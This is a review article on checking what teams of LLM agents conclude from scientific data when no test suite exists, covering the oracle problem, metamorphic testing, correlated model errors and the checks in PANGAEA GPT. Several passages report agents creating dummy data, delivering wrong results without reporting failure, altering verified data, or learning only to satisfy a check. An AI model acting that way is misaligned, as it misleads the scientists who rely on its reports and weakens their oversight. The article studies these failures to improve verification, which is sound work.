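# Checking what teams of LLM agents conclude from scientific data when there is no test suite

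## Agent teams, scientific data and the missing test suite

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text, including computer code. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, where it plans a step, runs code or another tool, and uses the result to plan the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work on one task, often under a supervisor agent that assigns the work and combines the results. Scientists now use these systems to find datasets, analyse and plot them, and write up the results.

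Somebody then has to check whether the write-up is right. Programmers check each new version of a program by running it on a test suite, a set of inputs whose correct outputs they already know. A new analysis of a new dataset seldom has an equivalent, because the correct output is what the scientist wanted to learn.

The teams vary in size and in how they divide the work. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes single agents that do everything, pairs in which one agent plans and the other executes (or one codes and the other reviews), and larger groups modelled on a software company, with managers, developers and testers. They all follow much the same working cycle, which *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes. A planner splits the problem into sub-tasks, the system uses tools to carry them out, and a verifier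 checks each intermediate result and either accepts it or sends the planner back to work.

### From request to conclusion

Suppose an oceanographer asks such a team whether the deep water of a certain fjord has lost oxygen since 1990. To plan the analysis, the supervisor has to decide what "deep" means (below the sill, or the lowest bottle of every cast?) and which months count, and the user may never notice these choices. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) calls a mistake at this point a scope error. It sorts wrong answers into five kinds that follow the order of an analysis: misreading the target, picking the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misdescribing how variables relate, and drawing a conclusion that the analysis does not support.

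A retrieval agent next searches the archive and picks files, and a coding agent cleans and combines them. Much can go wrong silently in these steps. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row was paired with every other and the resulting table had 25 rows. In another run, the agent joined two tables by keeping only the entries common to both, which dropped a whole year. Sometimes the result contains no real data at all. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) includes an error category for runs in which the agent created dummy data.

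The agent must then choose a statistical method that suits the measurements, but a generic one will usually execute just as well as the right one. In the biology tasks of *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, errors concentrated in the choice or use of the method (29.8%).

A plot can be wrong even when the headline number is right. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study on food delivery in extreme heat. The regression stores its estimate and both confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, so each value x must be converted to a percentage using 100[exp(x) − 1]. Converting all three gives an 18.0% increase in workload, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6% to 23.6%. An agent that converts only the estimate can still report the correct increase in the text, but its plotted confidence band will run from about 0.12 to 0.21, far below the estimate.

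Last, an agent writes the conclusion, and may read a chance fluctuation as a finding or a weak result as proof of no effect. Errors can also arise when agents pass data to each other. If the retrieval agent passes on oxygen in millilitres per litre and the next agent reads the figures as micromoles per kilogram, the mistake carries through every later step. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares this to a spreadsheet with a faulty formula that makes every later chart wrong, and proposes that agents query a value when it is handed over.

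Some of these steps fail more often than others. Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from published articles, each with a hidden reference analysis, and identified the first failure in each of 936 runs that did not fully succeed. Almost half (48.2%) failed first in selecting or transforming the data. Another 30.1% failed to run or to deliver the required files, and 11.9% failed in computing the result. The remaining 9.8% failed first in the plots, claims or record of sources. Because these figures count only the first failure in each run, they are weak evidence of how often agents would misplot or misinterpret data that they had prepared correctly. But a reviewer who sees only the final figure and text does not see the earlier steps where most of these failures began.

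### What a unit test gives a coding agent

A unit test is a short program that feeds a fixed input to code and compares the output with the known answer. It runs in seconds and returns a pass or fail that an agent can act on. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark that uses such tests to check real software repairs. One set of tests must change from failing to passing, which means the repair solved the problem, and another set must keep passing, which means it broke nothing else.

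The agent can use such a signal repeatedly without a human present. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users to give the agent a check it can run, because otherwise "'looks done' is the only signal available" and the user has to catch every mistake. Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, which makes data analysis software, write in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk that a model can write both code and tests and use the test results to improve the code, but that in data analysis it is often unclear whether the result is correct.

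Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, explain why more effort does not make up for a missing test suite. Each failed test rules out a program, so a coding agent that keeps trying narrows the candidates. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset can keep changing the cleaning, the model or the statistical test, but without new measurements, each change tends to add another plausible explanation. Fa and Culjak probably go too far when they call experiments the only way to rule out explanations, since they also recommend that agents run checks on existing data that would refute a false claim. Such checks can catch some wrong results, but passing them does not show that a result is right.

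*Research with AI Agents* (2026) finds the greatest gains in efficiency where verification can run automatically, above all in software. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues similarly observe that the successes in discovery that are easiest to audit pair the model with an automatic verifier. The purest case is a proof assistant that checks every line of a mathematical proof. Where verification can't be automated, the labour moves from writing to checking. According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes that a person may then need days or weeks to validate.

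Test suites can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct programs, and others check so little that incomplete programs pass. Experienced engineers could find these problems by comparing each task's problem statement, tests and reference solution. A new data analysis often comes with only a question and the data, so reviewers can't check it this way.

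Agents can and do write their own tests for scientific programs, but the tests tend to reflect the agent's misunderstandings. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) had agents write solvers for the finite element method, which computes how solid bodies deform by dividing them into small pieces. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its solver for a three-dimensional problem only on a perfect cube. The solver passed those tests but failed on a distorted mesh, and this came to light only because the researchers had their own check, with answers that did not come from the agent.

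### Did it run, did it do what was asked, is it true?

These are three different questions, and much confusion about how reliable agents are comes from treating the answer to an easy one as the answer to a harder one.

Some systems build their checking around whether the code ran, which the computer can report. *Research with AI Agents* describes SPARK, a system that tried each piece of generated code on ten small tiles of a tissue slide. If the code crashed, a reviewing agent got the error message and up to three attempts at a revision. A crash is a loud error and fairly harmless, because the agent can see it and recover. Silent errors, where code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result, are more dangerous. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) found both kinds in a handful of runs. All five baseline runs of a lithium-ion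 task contained silent errors, while stronger models on a copper task produced two loud errors and no silent ones.

It is harder to check whether the code did what the user asked. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs of DS-STAR, an agent with a built-in verification step, that had scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks. Of these, 405 (69.8%) were silent errors, meaning the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. Rules can catch some of these errors. Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that compares each operation with a record of its inputs and blocks, for example, a merge of two tables without a stated key. With RADAR, silent errors on the same 1,054 tasks fell from 405 to 289. Among delivered results, wrong transformations dropped from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Errors of scope are harder to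 catch with rules because a checker has to understand the question to see, for example, that the analysis covers the wrong years.

Agreement among the parts of a report is little evidence that its conclusion is true. Liu and colleagues compared agents' written claims with the agents' own numerical results. The two agreed in 91.8% of runs where the results were faithful to the reference and in 91.0% of runs where they were not, a ratio of about 1.01, so a match between text and numbers is almost no evidence that the numbers are right. Agreement between plot and numbers is slightly more informative (97.3% against 82.2%, a ratio of about 1.18). Agents usually report their results faithfully, but the results are often wrong, departing from the reference in 49.3% of the 718 runs that executed.

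"Faithful" here means faithful to a published analysis or an approved alternative. Published analyses can be mistaken, so even these figures do not directly measure whether a conclusion is true.

### Why the last question is so hard

The plainest reason for the missing test suite is that nobody knows the answer in advance. In software engineering, an oracle is any procedure that can determine whether an output is correct. The lack of one is an old problem with its own theory, and it is normal in research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 tasks from published science. In 70 of them, the agent had no way to tell from its working environment whether it was making progress, even though human scientists had already finished those tasks.

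There may also be more than one acceptable answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a later project in which 73 teams could not agree even on the direction of an effect in social policy. A checker that accepts only one reference answer would reject competent work in such cases.

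Fa and Culjak produced such a split just by giving two agents opposite instructions. They gave both agents the same American health survey and told one to find that vitamin D is linked to less depression and the other to find no link, using only defensible methods. Both succeeded. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower) for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood. The second found no significant association, but in the same units its interval runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The two analyses therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The second is mostly just less precise, which a checker that read only the conclusions would miss.

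Scientific data are also too untidy for a general-purpose test to work. Archives hold files in many formats, units and column names depend on the habits of whoever collected the data, and the documentation is often incomplete. Each field also has conventions that practitioners rarely write down because everyone in the field knows them. For example, oceanographers draw depth increasing downwards, and would send back a plot with the axis reversed even if all its numbers were correct.

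Finally, an early error can make later steps wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses, defines a cascade error as a step that is reasonable in itself but wrong because it relied on an earlier wrong result. Checking that step alone will not reveal the error. Checking every step once, in order, can also miss errors, because agents sometimes alter data that somebody has already verified, as *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* warns.

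### The problem as the builders of PANGAEA GPT stated it

In March 2025, Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, who had built such a team, gave an early and clear account of these difficulties in *Accelerating Earth Science Discovery via Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their system, PANGAEA GPT, works with PANGAEA, an archive of more than 400,000 Earth and environmental science datasets, from ship expeditions and sediment cores to the output of climate models. A supervisor directs agents for oceanography, geology and other fields to search the archive, analyse what they find and plot it.

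A major challenge in running the system, they wrote, was verifying that its output was correct and relevant when the data were so varied. Unlike software engineering, which has standardised test suites, Earth science had only a few benchmarks that could handle its terminology and mix of data. For plots, they knew of no "imaging benchmark" that covered the range of practice. Ecologists and biologists often plot in R, while oceanographers tend to prefer Python or Matlab, and the results range from distribution maps to cross-sections to correlation matrices, each with conventions "that generic validators rarely catch". Their response was to add validation agents with checklists for each field. The article is a perspective piece and gives no error rates, so although it is good evidence of what the builders struggled with, we can't tell from it how often their system was wrong.

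The gap in plot benchmarks has since narrowed. Liu and colleagues list two from 2026: SciVisAgentBench, which evaluates agents on multi-step scientific analysis and visualisation, and SciFigQual-Bench, which scores existing figures against their captions and manuscripts. Such benchmarks can measure how good an agent or a checker is on average, but they do not supply the answer for the fjord. An outsider checking a single result like that one would want at least to retrace the run, but often cannot. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a result.

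### Four kinds of check

Ren and colleagues group the checks built into scientific agents by who or what does the checking. In self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own output, but its blind spots can survive every round. In multi-agent critique, other agents with assigned roles review the output, though they may share the same biases. In human oversight, an expert checks the work at chosen points in the run, which slows it down, and experts can disagree. Tool-based validation uses methods such as executing the code, running a simulator or looking up a database rather than a model's opinion, but many fields have no mature tool for this.

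## Theory: what can be checked when the right answer is unknown

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", and added that nobody would need such a program if the correct answer were known (quoted in Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). Most programs that analyse a new dataset fit this definition.

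Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found the oracle problem to be one of the main obstacles to testing in science. Faults in scientific code have forced some scientists to retract papers. Others thought they had to change their physical model, and only later discovered that the problem was a small fault in the code.

Barr and colleagues describe what a check can do by comparing it with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer. A check D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). A unit test with one known answer is both sound and complete for the input it covers. Most checks on a scientific result are complete at best. Failing one of these partial checks shows that something is wrong, but passing it does not show that the result is right.

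### Physical limits and conservation laws

Suppose ten stations along a coast measure the winter sea surface temperature. Nine of them read 4.0 °C. The tenth reads 30.2 °F, which is −1.0 °C. An agent that overlooks the unit averages the ten numbers and reports a mean of 6.62 °C, when the true mean is 3.5 °C. The code runs without an error, and 6.62 °C is an ordinary temperature for the sea.

The simplest check is whether a value falls within a physically plausible range. Seawater freezes at about −1.9 °C and the open sea rarely gets warmer than 35 °C, so a programmer might reject anything outside −2 to 35 °C. All ten readings pass, including the 30.2, and so does the mean. A narrower range for this coast in winter, say −2 to 12 °C, would catch the error. But a narrower range depends on what somebody expects to find, and it could reject a real marine heatwave.

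Conservation laws are stricter because they tie several quantities together. Suppose the mean was 3.5 °C the day before and the top ten metres of water are well mixed. To warm that layer by 3.12 °C in a day, each square metre of sea would have to absorb about 128 million joules, an average of nearly 1,500 watts. Sunlight delivers only about 1,360 watts even above the atmosphere, so the reported mean is impossible unless a current brought in warmer water. But the check needs extra information and only catches large errors. A mean that was too high by 0.2 °C would require less than 100 watts, which a sunny day can supply.

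Comparison with neighbouring stations works best here. The tenth reading is 26.2 degrees above all the others, so the check also identifies which reading to examine. The tolerance must be wide enough to accept the corrected value of −1.0 °C, which is still 5 degrees below its neighbours. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, the check would reject the right data as well as the wrong data, so it would not even be complete. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, it catches the error and accepts the correction.

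A check that catches one error can miss a similar one. If all ten stations had reported in Fahrenheit, nine would read 39.2 and the tenth 30.2. The tenth would differ from the others by only 9 degrees, so all ten would pass the comparison with neighbours, but the range check would reject the nine readings of 39.2.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how the output must change when the input changes. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eᵃ. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, its outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1 (apart from rounding), and the tester can check this without knowing either correct value.

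*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides metamorphic testing into four steps. The tester writes down properties the program must have, called metamorphic relations, runs the program on some source inputs, derives follow-up inputs from them and runs those too, and then compares the outputs. The program is faulty if the outputs break a relation, but passing shows only that those relations held for those inputs. Fu and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of a program's necessary properties, so a tester can't know that the chosen relations cover everything.

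In the ten-station example, reordering the stations should not change the mean, and the program again returns 6.62. Adding 1 degree to every reading should raise the mean by 1 degree, and the program returns 7.62. Both tests pass because the program averages correctly. They don't detect the mistake, which was made before the averaging and is present in both runs.

A relation about units would do better. Suppose the data file has a unit column that the program ignores. The tester rewrites the first station's 4.0 °C as 39.2 °F and changes its label to match. The temperature of the sea has not changed, so the mean should stay the same, but the program now returns 10.14 instead of 6.62. The tester has found the fault without knowing that the true mean is 3.5. This only works if the tester thinks of units. If the file has no unit column, the tester can't run this test, and somebody has to notice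 from the values that one station is odd.

Hiremath, Claus and colleagues applied such relations to a small ocean-modelling program in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021). The program takes the height of the sea surface on a grid of 10 by 20 points, calculates the currents from the slope of the surface, and uses the currents to calculate the kinetic energy at 30 points in time. The grid is cyclic, so water leaving at one edge comes back in at the opposite edge. The researchers had two versions of the code, one of which ignored this rule.

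They then used the symmetries of the energy equation to find changes to the input that should leave the energy the same, such as swapping the two horizontal directions, reversing one of them, or scaling gravity and the Coriolis parameter (which describes the effect of the Earth's rotation) by the same factor. The faulty version passed all of these tests. It failed only when they shifted the whole grid cyclically in either direction. A shift moves different water to the edges, where the faulty version miscalculates the slope, so the energy changes.

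Hiremath and colleagues add that metamorphic testing can't prove an output correct, because it misses any error that leaves the relation intact. It also doesn't locate the fault. They still consider it better than the usual practice in ocean modelling, where the modeller looks at the output and judges, without a written rule, whether it is in the expected range. In the example of the ten stations, 6.62 °C would probably have passed the modeller's check too.

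*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) shows that a faulty program can pass a test based on a mathematically exact relation. Yu and Guo changed a 2 to a 1 in the formula for the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. For the signal [1, 0, 1, 0], the program then returned [2, 1, 0, 0] instead of [2, 0, 2, 0]. They tested it with the relation that adding a constant to the first number of the signal adds that constant to every number of the output. The faulty program passed because the wrong factor is multiplied by each number's position in the signal, and the first position counts as zero, so the error has no effect there.

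Two other checks did find the fault. One converted the output back into a signal, which gave [0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32] instead of the original. The other compared the output with that of a second implementation of the transform, run on the same input.

### Why agreement needs independence

A second implementation whose output is compared with the first's is called a pseudo-oracle. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed having a different team write the second program, or writing it in a different language. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use a similar idea, N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side and the majority decides the output. Many agent teams apply the same principle by having a second agent repeat an analysis or by taking a vote among several agents.

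In the example, if a second analyst reads the unit column, they get 3.5 °C, and both analysts recheck the data because their answers differ. But if the second analyst also assumes Celsius, they get 6.62 °C, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Two careful people could easily both make this assumption, because nine of the ten stations do use Celsius.

The value of agreement therefore depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose three analysts answer yes/no questions, such as whether the mean is above 5 °C, and each is wrong on 20% of them. The majority is wrong when at least two analysts are wrong. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the majority errs on 10.4% of questions. If they all err on the same questions, the majority errs on 20%, which is no better than a single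 analyst. The majority does worse than a single analyst if each of the three possible pairs is wrong on a different 10% of the questions, because each analyst still errs on 20% but the majority errs on 30%.

A unanimous answer looks more convincing than a bare majority, but its reliability depends even more on whether the errors are independent. If they are, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so only 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong. If errors are fully shared, every answer is unanimous and 20% are wrong.

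### Coinciding faults and diverging packages

Engineers long assumed that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. Two earlier experiments with N-version programming took an output to be correct when both versions agreed, so they could not have detected a shared mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

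Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given how often each program failed, independent errors would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and the common faults affected programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that debugging removes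 the idiosyncratic mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, the errors left after an agent tests its own work may be the ones that a second agent would also make.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 initial cases. On the million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the overlap. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a smaller circle is enough, with the longest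 side as its diameter.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The 31.5% of possible groups that still failed did so on about 416 cases each, and never on more than 419. Voting removed the failures that one program made alone and left a block of failures that several programs shared, most likely from the mistake with the circle.

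A disagreement is more informative, as a large experiment on working scientific software shows. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Competing firms had developed the packages in secret from one another, and many of the steps used published mathematical algorithms. The researchers gave every package the same data and wrote a 46-page document fixing the order of the steps and every parameter value.

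After the data had been read in, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures. By the stage when a geologist would interpret the output, they agreed to only about one significant figure. Experienced geoscientists who examined the results found differences large enough to change their conclusions, and Hatton remarks that such a difference could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. Different packages were the outlier at different steps, so no single package accounted for the disagreement.

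Some of the differences came from off-by-one errors, in which a program reads the neighbouring entry in a list. The researchers reported several discrepancies to the developers, who each time found a fault and made the discrepancy disappear by correcting it. Users with only one package would have seen no sign of these faults. Hatton therefore recommends verifying computed results with at least one independent implementation but, citing Knight and Leveson, warns that versions that agree may still be wrong.

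### How much language models share their errors

Language models are usually trained on much of the same text, so they can be expected to share errors, and several studies have found that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If models had picked among the wrong options at random, two models that were both wrong would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

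Voting can do worse than a single good model when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

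*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the human figure comes from other research, and because an unforeseeable event gives all forecasters an error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

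Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what shared errors cost. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of open-weight models, this rises to 8%. Correlation matters more for better checkers. If each accepts only 2% of false claims, the same correlation raises the overlap from 0.04% to about 0.5%, an increase of about thirteen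 times.

A common remedy is to take the second checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted changed little. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each checker's accuracy mattered more, so replacing an accurate checker with a less accurate one from another family may make the checking worse.

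These tests used short claims, exam questions and forecasts, and an analysis of a dataset can go wrong in many more ways. Two agents that misread a file in different ways will seldom get the same wrong mean, so exact agreement on a number is better evidence than agreement on a yes or no. But exact agreement gives little protection in the case of the Fahrenheit station, where every agent that makes the obvious mistake gets 6.62.

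### How often is a result wrong after it has passed?

The user of any check wants to know how likely a result that passes is to be wrong. That probability depends on three rates: the share of results that are wrong before the check (b), the share of wrong results that the check rejects (its recall, r), and the share of right results that it rejects (its false-alarm rate, f).

Take 1,000 results with b = 0.4, r = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Of the 400 wrong results, the check rejects 240 and passes 160. Of the 600 right ones, it rejects 60 and passes 540. So 700 results pass, and 160 of them (23%) are wrong. In general, a share b(1 − r) of all results is wrong and passes, and a share (1 − b)(1 − f) is right and passes, so the chance that a result which passed is wrong is

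b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A starting error rate of 40% is plausible, since 49.3% of the executed runs that Liu and colleagues examined departed from the reference. A check that catches 60% of errors lowers the error rate among the results that pass to 23%, but few scientists would publish results of which almost a quarter are wrong. To get the rate below 5%, the check has to catch about 93% of the errors. With a recall of 0.99, only 4 wrong results pass along with the 540 right ones, which is an error rate below 1%. Fewer false alarms would hardly help, since with recall still at 0.6 and no false alarms, 21% of the results that pass would be wrong.

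If a reviewer's recall is no higher than its false-alarm rate, a pass is no evidence that a result is correct. For example, if 40% of results are wrong, a reviewer that rejects 10% of all results at random leaves the error rate at 40% among the results it passes, even though its objections may seem careful.

A second check of the same quality helps if it misses different errors. If the two checks' misses and false alarms are independent, 64 wrong and 486 right results pass both checks, so 12% of the results that pass are wrong. If the second check misses exactly the errors the first one missed, all 160 wrong results still pass. The share of passing results that are wrong then stays at 23% or rises slightly, depending on how many more right results the second check rejects.

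Sending rejected work back reduces the share of passing results that are wrong only if the agent learns something from the rejection that makes its next attempt more likely to be right. Suppose an agent redoes each rejected analysis until it passes, and each new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the first. All 1,000 results eventually pass, and 23% of them are wrong. If the agent learns only how to satisfy the check, the check's recall falls and the share of wrong results rises.

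The formula is exact, but theory doesn't supply the numbers to put into it. A check's recall varies with the kind of mistake. The range check of −2 to 35 never catches the error when one of the ten stations is in Fahrenheit, but always catches it when all ten are in Fahrenheit. Its overall recall therefore depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs, which nobody can work out from the check's design.

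A user also cannot get the rates from the checkers' verdicts alone. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. When two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows the right answer. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for the shared error. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11%.

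There is no matching maximum. If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts agree just as they would if both models were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts can't rule out that everything two models agree on is false. Measuring the rates requires cases where the answer is known, for example because someone planted the error, had an expert work through the analysis, or removed the effect from the data to make a negative control.

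## Reports from builders: how agent teams check their own work

Most accounts of the checks inside working agent teams come from the people who built the teams. Builders usually demonstrate a system on a few analyses whose right answers nobody knew beforehand, so they can describe each check in detail but can't give its recall or false-alarm rate.

PANGAEA GPT, the agent team that works with the PANGAEA archive, is a good case to examine because *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes its full architecture and includes step-by-step logs of four analyses. The logs show which errors each check caught and, in a few places, which it missed.

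### The checks in PANGAEA GPT

Before any agent writes code, the system fetches each dataset's description and reduces it to five yes/no flags: whether the data have geographic coordinates, form a grid, include a depth axis, exceed a certain file size and carry a time index. The supervisor uses these flags to choose an agent. Gridded data with a depth axis go to an oceanographer agent, and a flat table without coordinates goes to an agent that may calculate but not plot. Other agents handle ecology, plotting and writing. The flags keep agents from opening files with the wrong tools, but they don't check the values, so a table with one station's temperatures mistakenly in Fahrenheit gets the same flags as a correct table.

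The agents run their Python code in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace. When code crashes, the agent that wrote it gets a traceback, Python's message showing the error and the line where it occurred. The agent then rewrites the code and runs it again.

If the agent still fails after a set number of attempts, the system passes the code, the traceback and the earlier attempts to a "Wise Agent". The main system uses GPT-5.2 and the Wise Agent uses another company's model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the theory that an error that traps one model in a loop may be easy for another to fix. Pantiukhin and colleagues write that this has resolved deadlocks in practice, but none of the four logged analyses needed it. The Wise Agent starts only after repeated failures, so it can't help with code that runs but gives a wrong result.

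In a separate check, a vision-language model scores each new figure out of ten for axis labels and units, the legend, the conventions of the field, overlapping text and general readability. (CMBAgent, a system for cosmology, has a similar plot judge.) If the score is too low, the plotting agent gets a list of faults and redraws the figure, for up to five rounds. In the logs, a figure that scored 7 was sent back and several that scored 8 passed. The rubric covers only what a reader can see in the image, so a clear plot of wrong numbers can score well.

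### Validators for a particular field

In 2025, Pantiukhin and colleagues described validation agents that act as gates after data retrieval, analysis and plotting. They compare the output with standard vocabularies, such as those of SeaDataNet, a European network of marine data centres, and flag suspicious metadata or unusual uses of a variable. They also check that depth increases downwards in oceanographic plots.

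Such rules are easy to run and precise, but they test the form of a result more than its content. In the fjord example, an agent reads oxygen values in millilitres per litre as micromoles per kilogram. Both units are valid, so a vocabulary check doesn't catch the error. A range check might miss it too. Six millilitres per litre indicates well-oxygenated water, while six micromoles per kilogram indicates almost no oxygen, but deep fjord water can really be that low in oxygen. The 2026 paper still lists automatic checks of unit conversions among the things the system needs.

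### Four analyses and their repairs

Two of the analyses compared observations with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past conditions that combines a model with measurements. At 135,678 points from ten moorings in the Fram Strait, the ocean reanalysis was 0.35 °C too warm on average, and its correlation with the measured temperatures was only 0.31. The other analysis compared air temperatures at 2,013 hourly positions of the icebreaker *Polarstern*. The user also asked for a wind diagram.

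A third analysis looked at whether microplastics in the Weddell Sea were more abundant where currents were slow. Across 21 stations, the rank correlation between current speed and microplastic abundance was −0.47 (p = 0.033). The last analysis compared jellyfish diversity on either side of 20°W in the North Atlantic.

Pantiukhin and colleagues report that the system resolved all five runtime errors without human help and that the vision critic went through 11 cycles. But the logs list 15 scorings of nine figures, and six of those scorings led to a redraw. The table sorts the repairs by what they fixed.

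| Analysis | Problem | Repair | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microplastics | Data service refused a depth of 0 m because its top layer is at 0.494 m | Asked for 0.494 m | Execution |
| Microplastics | Legend covered the map (3/10) | Moved the legend (9/10) | Layout |
| Moorings | Incompatible date formats | Converted both to one format | Execution |
| Moorings | Small type, and a depth curve that ran below zero (7/10) | Enlarged the type and cut the curve at zero (9/10) | Mostly layout |
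| *Polarstern* | 83 positions had no reanalysis value | Downloaded a slightly larger area | Completeness of the data |
| *Polarstern* | 13 labels for 12 classes of wind speed | Removed one label | Execution |
| Jellyfish | Logarithm of zero for absent species | Set those terms to zero | Execution and mathematics |
| Jellyfish | Overlapping text, then no unit on an axis (3, 4, 4 and 5/10) | Moved the text and labelled the axis "unitless" (9/10) | Layout |

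The repairs to the missing values and the logarithm come closest to addressing scientific correctness. Neither problem crashed the code. The agent noticed the 83 missing values itself and learned of the logarithm problem from a warning. Setting the p ln p terms to zero where p is zero was mathematically right, because p ln p approaches zero as p does.

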